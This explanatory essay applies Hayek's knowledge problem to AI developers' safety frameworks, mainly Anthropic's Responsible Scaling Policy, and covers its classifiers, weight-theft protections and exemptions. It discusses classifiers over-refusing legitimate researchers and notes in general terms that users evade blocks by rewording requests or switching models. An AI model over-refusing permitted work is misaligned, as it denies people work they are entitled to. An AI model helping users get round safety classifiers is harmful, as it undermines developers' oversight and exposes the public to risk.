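# Hayek's Knowledge Problem and AI Developers' Own Safety Frameworks

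## What are the knowledge problem and an AI safety framework?

The knowledge problem is an argument about the limits of central planning. In its best-known form, published in 1945, the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) argued that the knowledge a planner would need to run an economy is scattered among the people who live in it, and that no single mind or office can collect it. An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023.

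Hayek died some thirty years before these frameworks appeared, and he wrote about ordinary goods such as tin, screws and paper bags. His argument is still relevant because writing a framework means planning with incomplete knowledge. A few people inside a company decide in advance which model abilities would be dangerous and what they will do if they find them, but they don't know most of the people who will use the model, misuse it or be harmed by it. A reader of Hayek could see this as the mistake he warned against, or as the kind of decentralized, correctable trial he preferred to a single plan.

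### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) first supposes that a planner has all the relevant information, knows what everyone prefers and knows what means are available. Finding the best plan is then a problem of pure logic, and economists had already worked out that the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods must be the same in all their uses. That rate is the amount of one good that just makes up for the loss of a little of another. As an invented example, suppose that a tonne of copper can replace two tonnes of tin in one factory and three in another. Moving a tonne of copper from the first factory to the second frees three tonnes of tin there, and two of those can go back to the first. Both factories make as much as before and a tonne of tin is left over, so the best plan must leave no such swap available.

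Hayek objects that nobody can ever do this calculation. "Data" is Latin for "things given", and he asks, in effect, to whom they are given. Economic theorists assume the data, but in the economy itself they exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. A society's real problem is therefore how to use knowledge that no one holds in full.

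He then argues that the dispute over planning is about who should do it, since he counts any decision about how to use resources as planning. One authority could plan for the whole system, or many people could plan separately, which he calls competition. Between these is planning by organised industries, which he calls monopoly. In his view, the better arrangement is the one that makes fuller use of existing knowledge, and which one does so depends on the kind of knowledge.

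Hayek concedes that a planner may handle scientific knowledge well, because a group of well-chosen experts may have the best of it, though somebody must then choose the experts. But he thinks this is only a small part of the problem. Most people also have local knowledge, which he calls knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, somebody knows of a machine that is partly idle, or of surplus stock that could tide a firm over an interruption in supplies. A shipper earns his living by using tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Each of these people knows more about his own situation than anyone else, experts included, and society benefits from what he knows only if he makes the decision himself or willingly helps whoever does.

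Hayek says that economic problems arise only when something changes, so drawing up a comprehensive plan would be far less formidable if circumstances stayed the same. Planners tend to believe that little changes from day to day, and he suspects that statistics mislead them. Totals look steady because people keep making small adjustments, as when one supplier steps in at once after another fails to deliver. People also can't send their local knowledge to the centre as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in place, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those differences.

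From this Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" must make the decisions. But that solves only half the problem, because this person sees little beyond his own surroundings. He has to fit what he does into what everyone else is doing, and nearly anything that happens anywhere might affect what he should do. Hayek answers that this person needs to know surprisingly little. He does not need to know why one size of screw has become hard to get, only how much harder it is to get than the other things he could use, and he can see that from the price.

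Hayek illustrates the mechanism with an example in which somebody finds a new use for tin, or one of the sources of supply disappears. He thinks it "very significant" that it does not matter which. A few people know of the new demand directly and switch resources to it, which leaves a gap where the tin used to go. Others notice the gap, without necessarily knowing what caused it, and fill it from somewhere else, which opens another gap. Meanwhile, tin becomes more expensive, so everyone who buys it uses less, and some turn to substitutes. The substitutes then become scarcer, so the people who had always used them economise too, and the effect spreads to the substitutes of the substitutes and to everything made of tin. Tens of thousands of people change what they do in the right direction without being ordered to, though perhaps only a handful know the original cause.

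The price tells the buyer of tin only that some of the tin he used to consume is now worth more to somebody else, not who that is, where the shortage began or whether it will last. Hayek compares him to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. Hayek thinks the most important fact about prices is how little people need to know to act on them. He doesn't claim that the adjustments are perfect, and he notes that the mechanism works less well as prices become more rigid.

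Hayek says that people stumbled on this system without designing it and learned to use it without understanding it, as they did with language. He later used the term "spontaneous order" for a pattern that arises from many people's actions without anyone having designed it. Its opposite is an organisation, such as a firm, which somebody arranges to serve set ends. He claimed only that no one had yet designed an alternative to the market system that kept certain features which even its critics valued, above all the freedom of individuals to choose their pursuits and so to use what they know. He denied having said that evolution miraculously produces the best possible system.

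### Knowledge and computing power

If Hayek had meant only that planners calculate too slowly, his argument would barely apply to AI developers, who run some of the largest computers in the world, and it would apply less every year.

Some of his opponents did take him to mean that. The Polish economist Oskar Lange, who argued the socialist side of the debate, called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought a computer could solve the simultaneous equations in under half a second. *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and human flourishing, quotes him as the model of a computational reading of Hayek, in which the facts all exist and the planner's problem is collecting and processing them fast enough. The essay defends an epistemic reading, in which much of what the planner needs is a kind of knowledge that can't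 be collected at any speed.

Lange's reading is understandable, but the 1945 essay contradicts it on the main point. Much of the essay is about communication, and Hayek describes the price system as a kind of telecommunications. His remark about statistics, though, concerns what local knowledge loses when somebody turns it into figures, and a faster machine would only process the same incomplete figures sooner. Even if a computer can solve the equations, somebody still has to supply the numbers. Towards the end, Hayek also discusses the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had argued that the value of machines and materials follows from the value consumers put on the finished goods. Hayek replies that it follows only for a mind that already knows all the facts, including the conditions of supply. Showing that the facts would determine the answer if one mind knew them is, he writes, "to assume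 the problem away".

Cosmos Institute adds two arguments. The weaker one is about tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that we know more than we can tell. A bank manager meeting a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan may sense that something is wrong without being able to list the cues. An engineer training a model on such meetings would first have to choose what to record (the transcript and the accounts, say, but not the handshake), and that choice would already use the judgment he hoped the model would learn. This is a fair point about datasets, but Polanyi also thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, and cars now drive themselves. Cosmos Institute admits this and answers that driving is a narrow physical task, whereas the bank manager is interpreting people. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig,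 whom it cites as opponents, argue that AI can codify a good deal of tacit knowledge from images, language and sensor data, and so reduce the old advantages of decentralisation.

The stronger argument concerns knowledge that does not exist yet. In 1979 Akio Morita of Sony launched the Walkman over his colleagues' objections. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The surveys were sound, but people did not want the product until it existed and they had seen others using it. Hayek made this point more fully after 1945, describing competition as a way to discover facts that nobody would otherwise learn. Better sensors or processors cannot solve this problem, because a machine cannot record the result of a trial that no one has run. This version of the argument also most closely fits the situation of an AI developer, which has to judge a model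 before the public has used it.

### One entry in a safety framework

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It is now in its ninth version, and Anthropic (2026) described it as voluntary when announcing version 3.0 that February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on a table. Each row begins with a capability threshold, which describes a level of ability at which the company thinks stronger protection is necessary.

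The first row covers existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold depends on uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success compared with the tools they already have. A model that only repeats information found in any library provides very little uplift.

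The policy gives surprisingly little detail about how models will be tested. Anthropic writes that it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In October 2024 it stopped naming its tests beforehand, arguing that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or signal danger too early. It instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model is still well short of the threshold. The tests are listed in the system card, the technical report released with a new model. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic listed expert red teaming (specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model), a set of automated evaluations, and two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario.

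Because the company has to make the case for safety, doubt counts against the model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 gives a clear example. After uplift trials, red teaming and many biology tests, the company had not shown that the model could give dangerous help but could not rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. By September 2026 the doubt had mostly gone. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had the ability the row describes, though the model fell short of the next row, which covers help with novel weapons that would otherwise take rare experts to develop.

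The safeguards for this row are called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. Some of them limit what users can get from the model. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to spot dangerous exchanges, check users' prompts and the model's answers. In the plans Anthropic published in October 2024, the classifier checking the answers was to update its score as the model produced each fragment of text, so that it could stop a bad answer partway through. The company also planned slower monitoring of finished conversations and a procedure for patching newly found jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. Vetted users with a good reason can get exemptions. The other ASL-3 safeguards protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without classifiers. The 2024 plans included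 a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the weights, and fake weights as decoys to catch intruders.

The threshold, test and safeguard together form what people in the field call an if-then commitment: if a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguard. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an unofficial summary of the February announcement, uses the term for the policy as a whole. The attraction is that a developer can promise an expensive safeguard without having to guess when it will be needed.

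The promise has varied in firmness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. The difference is small for the row on existing weapons, because Anthropic undertakes to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own recommendation too. Under that recommendation, a developer should make "a strong argument" that neither misuse of its products nor theft of its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

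Other rows are harder to test than this one. The threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. By Anthropic's arithmetic, if progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace means roughly an 81-fold gain, or two years' growth in one. The company will count the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outside reviewers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had been looking at the models of that July. Their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it was plausible that those models had already met the threshold, although the reviewers agreed with Anthropic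 that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### Who has a framework

Eleven companies have followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, last updated in March 2026. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published frameworks. Many of these companies modelled their documents on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since used the frameworks as a foundation for regulation.

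### Two readings

On one reading, the frameworks are the sort of thing Hayek favoured. Each developer writes its own, using what its staff learn from models that outsiders cannot inspect as closely, and revises it when it proves wrong. Anthropic, for example, calls its policy "a living document". Other developers can copy what works, and no central board has to decide for all of them.

On the opposing reading, the frameworks repeat the planner's error on a smaller scale. A few people in each company forecast what future models will be able to do and how strangers will use them, then write restrictions based on those forecasts. The restrictions apply to millions of users, and a wrong forecast also exposes people who have never used the model to risk.

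Few authors have applied Hayek by name to company frameworks. Cosmos Institute, for instance, uses him to argue against the hope that an AI could plan an economy, but does not discuss developers' own policies. Both readings are therefore reconstructions from Hayek's premises, not positions he took.

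## Is a company's safety framework a form of central planning?

A company's safety framework is not central planning in Hayek's sense. In the debates of the 1940s, central planning meant directing a whole economic system according to one unified plan. A developer that writes a safety framework plans for one company, and other companies write their own plans. Hayek regarded this kind of separate planning as competition, so a framework seems to fit the arrangement he preferred.

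That answer is correct but incomplete. In the same passage, Hayek says that planning, "whoever does it", has to use knowledge that somebody else holds at first and that must somehow reach the planner. A company is much smaller than an economy, but it still has this problem. The knowledge it needs is spread among staff in separate departments, and its framework also restricts customers, whose work it hardly knows. The economists who developed these ideas were not writing about AI, so applying the ideas to safety frameworks is a reconstruction.

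### Organisations and spontaneous orders

Hayek develops his contrast between organisations and spontaneous orders in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, whose first volume appeared in 1973. An organisation has to stay simple enough for its maker to survey, whereas a spontaneous order, which has no purpose of its own, can become far more complicated than anyone can grasp, because each member adjusts to circumstances that he knows and most of the others don't. Hayek compares a spontaneous order to a crystal. A chemist can't build a crystal atom by atom, but she can create the conditions in which the atoms arrange themselves if she gives up control over the details.

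Hayek calls organisations the most powerful method of coordination for many limited tasks. He had already written in *Kinds of Order in Society* (Hayek, 1964) that many human achievements rest on them. He counts families, farms, firms and governments as organisations. In a free society, though, no single organisation directs all the others. Each arranges its own affairs, and their dealings with one another form a spontaneous order.

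An organisation's rules also differ from those of a spontaneous order. They fill the gaps that commands leave by telling people how to carry out their assigned tasks, so they vary with the job and make sense only in light of the organisation's aims. The rules of a spontaneous order, such as contract law, apply to whole classes of people whom the lawmaker can't name, in cases he can't foresee, whatever those people are trying to do.

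Much of a safety framework is of the organisational sort. When Anthropic planned to require more than one person to authorise access to a model's weights, it was giving its own staff a procedure that served an aim its leaders had chosen. A business does the same when it requires two signatures on a large cheque, and nothing in Hayek's work counts against either practice.

Hayek thinks an organisation can sensibly add rules to its commands, but an authority can't improve a spontaneous order by adding isolated commands to its general rules. Each member of the order balances many considerations, most of which the authority can't see. If the authority dictates one of a member's actions, it upsets that balance, because it acts on different knowledge and for different ends. Such commands, he writes, deprive the order's members "of the possibility of using their knowledge for their purposes". Whether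 a developer ever issues commands of this sort depends on how it treats its users, who are not part of its organisation.

### Why firms give orders

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if, as economists said, prices draw labour and materials to wherever they are worth most. Within a factory, a workman moves from one department to another because he is ordered to, not because relative prices have changed. Coase quotes the economist D. H. Robertson, who described firms as "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation.

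His answer is that using prices has costs, because people have to find out what the relevant prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces this series of contracts with a single one, under which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This suits a buyer who knows he will need something done but not yet which of several things, since the contract sets the limits and leaves the details until later.

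Firms don't take over the whole economy, because directing work inside a firm also has costs. As a firm grows, the person running it makes more mistakes and uses people and equipment less well, especially if the firm's activities are far apart or unlike one another, or if prices are likely to change. Coase expects a firm to expand until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as making it on the market or leaving it to another firm.

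A developer's safety work fits this account well. Nobody can write a complete contract for testing a model that doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows what it will be able to do. It is cheaper to employ people, give them an aim and decide on the tests later. Anthropic's refusal to name its evaluations in advance looks less evasive given that employers leave details open for the same reason. The comparison is limited, however, because the public, to whom Anthropic addresses its policy, can't settle those details later as an employer can.

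Coase also discussed the comparison with central planning. The economist Durbin had told critics of planning that businessmen already have to solve the planner's problems. Coase partly agreed, but he thought it important that governments impose planning on an industry, whereas firms arise voluntarily because they are a more efficient way to organise production. He joked that a competitive system therefore has an "optimum" amount of planning.

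This difference limits the exemption. Engineers choose to work for a developer and can leave it. If it organises them badly, its costs rise and a rival can undercut it. A company's rules for its own staff and machines are therefore not central planning in any sense that should worry a follower of Hayek. But Coase was explaining efficient production, and a safety framework is also meant to protect people who have never dealt with the company. A developer that spends less on protecting them may well have lower costs, and it won't lose business to rivals as a result. Coase's argument explains why a developer would make its own safety rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are good.

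### Who knows what inside a company

A company's managers still lack knowledge that their staff have, even when the law or an economist calls the company an organisation. Hayek says that anyone who organises other people must want them to use knowledge that the organiser doesn't have. If one person decided every detail, the organisation could use only what that person knew. A sensible organiser therefore gives orders only about who does which job, for what purpose and roughly how, and leaves the rest to the people doing the work. He thinks the people at the top of the most complex organisations decide little more than people's functions and the general aim.

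Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, start from Hayek's 1945 essay and object that he never explains how decisions come to rest with the people who have the knowledge. They call knowledge "general" if it is easy to pass on and "specific" if it is hard. Knowledge is passed on only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so selling someone a physics textbook doesn't count. Prices and quantities are general knowledge, while the quirks of a particular machine are specific. They also consider scientific knowledge specific, whereas Hayek was more willing to leave it to a body of experts.

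To decide well, a person needs the relevant knowledge, so people must either bring him that knowledge or give the decision to someone who already has it. In a market, people do the second by buying and selling. Someone who sees a better use for a half-empty ship can pay for the space, and he keeps the profit or bears the loss. A company can only partly copy this. It can let a machine operator decide how to run and maintain his machine, but it can't let him sell the machine and keep the money. Since he has no stake in what the machine is worth, he may run it to suit himself, so the company has to measure his performance and reward or punish him for it. Jensen and Meckling consider this inherently less efficient than ownership and conclude that firms survive only if other advantages, such as economies of scale, make up for it.

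One of their observations bears directly on safety. After a bad decision, it is often obvious that a single fact would have changed it and that someone could easily have passed it on. But that person didn't know beforehand which fact would matter, so they would have had to pass on the whole body of facts it belonged to, most of which nobody would ever use. Managers who ask afterwards why no one mentioned the fact usually forget how many others also went unmentioned.

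### Gogoll's ethical knowledge gap

In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) applies this line of thought to software companies, asking why they keep building things that conflict with principles they sincerely hold. He blames three mechanisms, which he calls dispersal, interpretive deficit and credibility attenuation, and doubts that bad will or poor training is the main cause.

Knowledge is also dispersed inside a company, which creates the problem Hayek described. One developer knows that a cache, a temporary store of data, keeps users' records for 72 hours after they ask the company to delete them. Someone else knows who the users are and what the company promised them. Neither can recognize the breach of privacy without the other's knowledge.

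Budgets and performance targets are poor substitutes for prices, but an ordinary inefficiency would eventually show up in them and give managers some warning. Gogoll argues that ethically relevant knowledge has no such substitute. Violating somebody's privacy doesn't make the cache more expensive, and the company sees a cost only after people outside it have been harmed.

The interpretive deficit is that a person may know a fact without seeing what it means. Engineers can fully describe the cache in terms of speed, storage and reliability, and in those terms it is a sensible compromise, so nothing prompts them to look for another description. Gogoll suspects that experience may make this worse, because senior engineers have had longer to get used to the same categories, but he says this needs testing.

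Credibility attenuation occurs when someone does raise the alarm. Her colleagues trust her judgment about the code more than her judgment about its ethical meaning. They may turn her worry into a measurement task or refer it to the legal department, whose lawyers don't understand the code and advise everyone to proceed with caution.

His longest example is a system that sets insurance prices. A data engineer sees that it uses information about customers' neighbourhoods, which improves its predictions but also correlates with race and income. The actuaries know what the company will use the scores for. The lawyers know that the rules on such stand-ins for race are unclear, and the marketing staff know that the company advertises its fairness. Someone would have to put all this together to see that the company may be charging people by race while promising not to.

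Gogoll also gives the argument a simple formal shape. For a given decision, let R be the set of ethically relevant connections between the technical facts and the facts about how people will use the product. Let U be the set of those connections that actually influence the decision. The gap is then

G = 1 − |U| / |R|

where the bars stand for the number of items in a set. In his illustration a decision involves ten such connections. Someone in the company is in a position to see six of them, people recognise three, and one carries enough weight to affect the outcome. The gap is 1 − 1/10, or 90%.

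He also claims that fixing one mechanism alone brings no net improvement, but his own numbers contradict this. If the company begins to take every recognised concern seriously and changes nothing else, three connections influence the decision and the gap falls from 90% to 70%. He is right in his more careful claim that no single remedy closes the gap, but one remedy can narrow it a good deal. The insurance company and its numbers are invented, so the field studies he cites are better evidence. In those studies, people working on fairness in machine learning faced unclear responsibilities and had little power to make decisions.

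A developer with a safety framework is somewhat better placed than the companies he describes. Part of the trouble with the cache was that the engineers had no category for what was wrong with it. Once a company has written down that help with biological weapons is a catastrophic risk and put someone in charge of it, an engineer who notices something relevant has a name for it and a person to tell. This is close to what Gogoll calls a "translation layer", a practice that gives developers new categories, gets their judgment taken seriously and gathers local knowledge at selected points without trying to collect all of it. A framework can do this for the risks it covers, but it doesn't help with risks nobody thought to include, and staff who have learned to look for the listed dangers may be slower to notice others.

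### How Anthropic put ASL-3 into practice

Anthropic's experience with its ASL-3 safeguards shows how much knowledge keeping a single promise can require. Researchers could train a classifier to spot dangerous exchanges, but it couldn't protect anyone until people in many other parts of the company had done their own work. Engineers had to build it into the systems that serve the models, keep it fast and cheap to run, and adapt those systems whenever the classifier changed. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it had blocked, decide on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partner companies offering the models on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. These people had different managers and other priorities, and they did not all agree about what was dangerous.

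Prices would not have brought the departments together. Each would have had sound local reasons to delay the classifiers, because a company's figures reflect slower products and annoyed customers but not attacks that never happened. The policy gave all the departments a goal that didn't depend on those figures. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, met regularly with people from many departments and had a say in decisions that might weaken the protection.

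The adviser who led the drafting of version 3.0, and who reported to that officer, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. He is much less certain that the result was worth all the effort. His belief deserves some weight because he saw the work from the inside, but he also helped invent this kind of policy, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have acted without one.

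The arrangement is close to the kind of organisation Hayek described, in which leaders set an aim and assign responsibility, and the people who know the systems work out the rest. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, whom Gogoll cites, distinguish formal authority, which a company can assign to anyone, from real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information. The Responsible Scaling Officer had formal authority but depended on engineers for much of the information that real authority requires. Writing a public report on the safeguards helped to reduce that dependence, because someone had to gather information from many sources in one place. The staff gained a much better idea of where the protection was weakest.

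Security went less smoothly. To protect the weights from theft, the company concentrated on a few measures, mainly limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy something as large as a model. Staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access had to be unable to steal the weights, which the adviser considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders, and he believes the company would probably have met that lower standard without the limits. He still considers the limits a fairly good bet, but he worries that they took effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

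This difficulty is familiar from Hayek, who thought that economists overlooked how much of a manager's energy goes into the constant small adjustments that keep costs from rising. Much of computer security also depends on small adjustments. The person who maintains a system is likely to know its minor weaknesses, but a target set from the top favours measures that people at the top can name. The jailbreak goal avoided this problem because it was fairly clear what success would look like, and staff could look for ways to achieve it. In security, success was unclear, and a few prominent measures came to stand in for it.

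The company still faces what Jensen and Meckling call the control problem, which is getting people to use their discretion for the organisation's ends. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals. The adviser expects staff to pursue them because failure would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. Ordinary companies control their staff in the same way, and the method has the same weaknesses at Anthropic.

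### What users know

A user who accepts a developer's terms of service doesn't join the company or take on its aims. The developer's rules apply to her as a member of the wider order.

A microbiologist working on a vaccine might ask a model about the pathogen she studies. She knows why she needs the answer, what her laboratory's licence covers and who supervises the work. The classifier has only the text of the conversation. If it blocks the answer, the company's guess about what people who write such things might want overrides what she knows about her own research. She cannot fix this by explaining herself, because someone planning an attack could give the same explanation.

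For Hayek, a lot would depend on whether such a block is a general rule or an isolated command. It resembles a general rule in several ways. The company announces it in advance, it covers everyone outside the exempted groups without naming anybody, and it leaves the microbiologist free to decide what to work on. Hayek also accepted that a society must enforce some rules that each person would gain by ignoring. A ban on helping people build weapons would surely be one of them.

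But Hayek also expected people to apply such rules themselves, to facts they know. A vaccine researcher can judge, correctly, that a law against making biological weapons doesn't affect her, and if the police disagree, she can explain herself to a court. With a classifier, the company makes that judgment for her, one exchange at a time and with less evidence than she has. So although the written policy is much like a law, an individual block is more like an order from someone who doesn't know the circumstances.

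A defender of the developers could answer that a company, unlike a government, is declining to provide a service, as a pharmacist may decline to sell a customer poison. The researcher can still ask a colleague, go to a library or use another company's model. Coase's contrast between voluntary firms and imposed plans supports this answer, and it is a good answer as long as she has real alternatives. She has fewer than she might think, because partners' platforms use the same classifiers. If the other developers adopted the same blocks, they would come close to the planning by organised industries that Hayek placed halfway between competition and a central plan.

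A deeper reason to doubt that Hayek would simply side with the researcher is that leaving a decision to the person who knows most is good advice only if that person's interests are roughly in line with other people's. When Hayek's shipper fills a half-empty steamer, he uses his knowledge to benefit both himself and his customers. A would-be poisoner also has local knowledge, namely what he intends to do, but he will use it to harm others. Inside a company, wages and performance reviews help align people's interests. A developer has no such influence over an anonymous user, and often can't tell the poisoner from the microbiologist by the text alone.

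Users can also work around a developer's restrictions. Hayek begins his chapter on the two orders with Adam Smith's "man of system", who arranges people like chess pieces and forgets that they move on their own. A user whose request is blocked can reword it or try another model, whether she wants a vaccine or a weapon. Users with the worst intentions may also be the most willing to make that effort.

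### False positives and exemptions

A false positive is a harmless exchange that a classifier flags by mistake. When real attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier produces many false positives. Suppose that a million conversations touch on sensitive biology and that ten of them come from people who want a weapon. The classifier stops nine of those ten and wrongly stops 1% of the others. It blocks nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so more than 99.9% of the people it blocks are innocent.

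The classifier may still be worth having. If each mistaken block costs a researcher $20 worth of time, the mistakes cost about $200,000 in total. The company is right to block if stopping an attacker prevents, on average, more than about $22,000 of harm. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, even a very small chance that the model's help would have made the difference is enough to justify blocking.

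However, nobody gives the company these numbers. It can count the requests it blocks, but it can't see whether a particular researcher lost a minute or gave up a promising line of work. It doesn't know how many attackers there are, and it has to estimate from trials how much the model would have helped them. Customer complaints provide some of the missing information. Like prices, they come from people acting on what they know, but they are a much cruder signal. A large customer who threatens to leave will probably get the company's attention, while a student who closes the window may leave no record of how the block affected him.

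Exemptions for vetted users go further, because they depend on facts about the person as well as the text. They use both of Jensen and Meckling's methods. An applicant first gives the company some of her knowledge by showing who she is and why she needs access. If the company accepts her case, it gives her part of the decision, and she can judge which of the exempted questions her work requires. This is much closer to Hayek's idea of leaving decisions to the man on the spot.

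Vetting is still only a partial remedy. An applicant can easily prove where she works and what licence she holds, but it is harder to prove that a hunch is worth following. Vetting therefore tends to suit established laboratories better than independent researchers or people who come to biology from another field. She also has to apply before she can ask a question, so she must know in advance that she will need access. Hayek's examples of local knowledge include opportunities that last only a moment, and approval next month does not help a researcher whose question matters this afternoon.

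The company can also make the opposite mistake and exempt somebody dangerous, which would lift the safeguard for a person who worked to escape it. That is a good reason to be careful, and Anthropic has another because it reports publicly on its safeguards. When staff consider changing a classifier or granting an exemption, someone often points out that they will have to explain the change in the next update. The adviser welcomes this pressure because it discourages risky changes without forbidding them. It may also discourage harmless exemptions, since the company has to account in public for each safeguard it loosens but not for the research its classifiers prevented.

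## Do safety frameworks work as decentralised experiments?

Safety frameworks partly work as decentralised experiments. Developers write different rules, copy one another and revise freely, which is much of what a follower of Hayek would want. But they rarely find out which rules protect people better, and there is little sign that customers prefer the developers who have such rules. When nobody can measure what a safety rule achieves, it is hard to tell whether a company dropped it because of something it learned or because the rule was expensive.

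### Competition as discovery

In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture, Hayek compares markets to sporting contests, examinations and prizes, which would be pointless if everyone knew the results beforehand. He thought economists had overlooked this, because their model of perfect competition assumes that producers already know the cheapest methods and what buyers want. Real producers have to find these things out by trying, and many learn from their losses that they guessed wrong.

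Hayek accepts that nobody can check directly how well competition has uncovered the facts, because the checker would need to know the facts already. We can only check whether societies that rely on competition do better than societies that don't. A defender of safety frameworks is in the same position. Because nobody knows the ideal framework, she can only compare the frameworks with other arrangements, such as no frameworks at all or a single rule for everyone.

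The lecture is mainly about goods and ways of producing them. The economist Edward Stringham makes a related argument about rules in *Private Governance* (2015), which describes how exchanges and firms have kept order where the state could not or would not. In seventeenth-century Amsterdam, the courts refused to enforce many contracts for the later sale of shares, but traders mostly honoured them because a defaulter would struggle to find anyone to trade with again. London brokers met in coffee-houses, wrote defaulters' names on a board, and eventually set up their own premises, from which they could exclude people. An exchange with good rules attracted more traders, so its members had a reason to look for them.

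One of Stringham's modern cases is the payments company PayPal, which was losing a great deal of money to fraud in its early years. The police could do little about anonymous thieves in other countries, so PayPal's engineers wrote software that picked out suspicious patterns of payments for staff to investigate. An AI developer's classifiers do a similar job. But PayPal paid for the frauds it missed, so it could see from its own accounts whether the software was working.

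Holden Karnofsky, the adviser who led the drafting of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and wanted them to be a testbed. He thought lawmakers would find it easier to require a safeguard that several developers had already adopted and found bearable. He also regarded Anthropic's original policy as a first version, and he thinks the first version of most things is pretty bad. His testbed differs from Hayek's market in that he expected governments, more than customers, to pick out the successful rules.

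### What the experiment needs

Neither Hayek nor Stringham set out conditions for an experiment with safety rules, but some can be reconstructed from their arguments. Developers have to try different rules, or there is nothing to compare. They need feedback on how each rule worked, soon enough to act on it. Selection has to favour developers with better rules, as it favoured the better exchanges. Other developers must be able to see and imitate the better rules, and everyone must be free to revise a rule that has failed.

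| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | No threshold for cyberattacks, but one for sabotage by AI systems | Two thresholds for cyberattacks; dropped persuasion in 2025 | Added harmful manipulation in 2025 |
| Feedback | Regular risk reports; slow and ambiguous trials | A serious accident in July 2026 | Tests of new models; a dispute over whether one update needed them |
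| Selection | Some effect on recruitment, according to its chief executive | No clear evidence | No clear evidence |
| Imitation | Published first; promises an effort to match rivals' better safeguards | Followed after three months | Followed after eight months |
| Freedom to revise | Nine versions by July 2026 | New version in April 2025; announced a rewrite in August 2026 | New versions in February and September 2025 |

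### Variation and imitation

The three developers disagree about which dangers a framework should cover. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities it tracks, planning to address it through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

They differ over cyberattacks too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, classed the company's model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic has no such threshold. Its earlier policies listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment, but version 3.0 left them out, along with radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not explain why, but Williams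 and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

Anthropic deals with some risks outside the policy, so its customers are not necessarily less protected against cyberattacks. But the two companies have made opposite judgments about what a framework should cover, and a central board would have had to choose one of them. This is the strongest point in favour of the Hayekian reading.

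The variation is limited because all three companies combine thresholds with tests and safeguards, and many others modelled their documents on Anthropic's. Developers can compare versions of this one design to learn which is better, but they can't learn from this whether a quite different design would have been better than all of them.

Developers have been quick to imitate Anthropic's safety practices. Anthropic says its policy's successes include OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopting broadly similar frameworks, and some companies now using classifiers against biological weapons much like its own. Since version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if there is strong evidence that the safeguard is considerably better than its own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. It does not promise to delay a model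 while it catches up. Anthropic also concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether promises of this kind apply.

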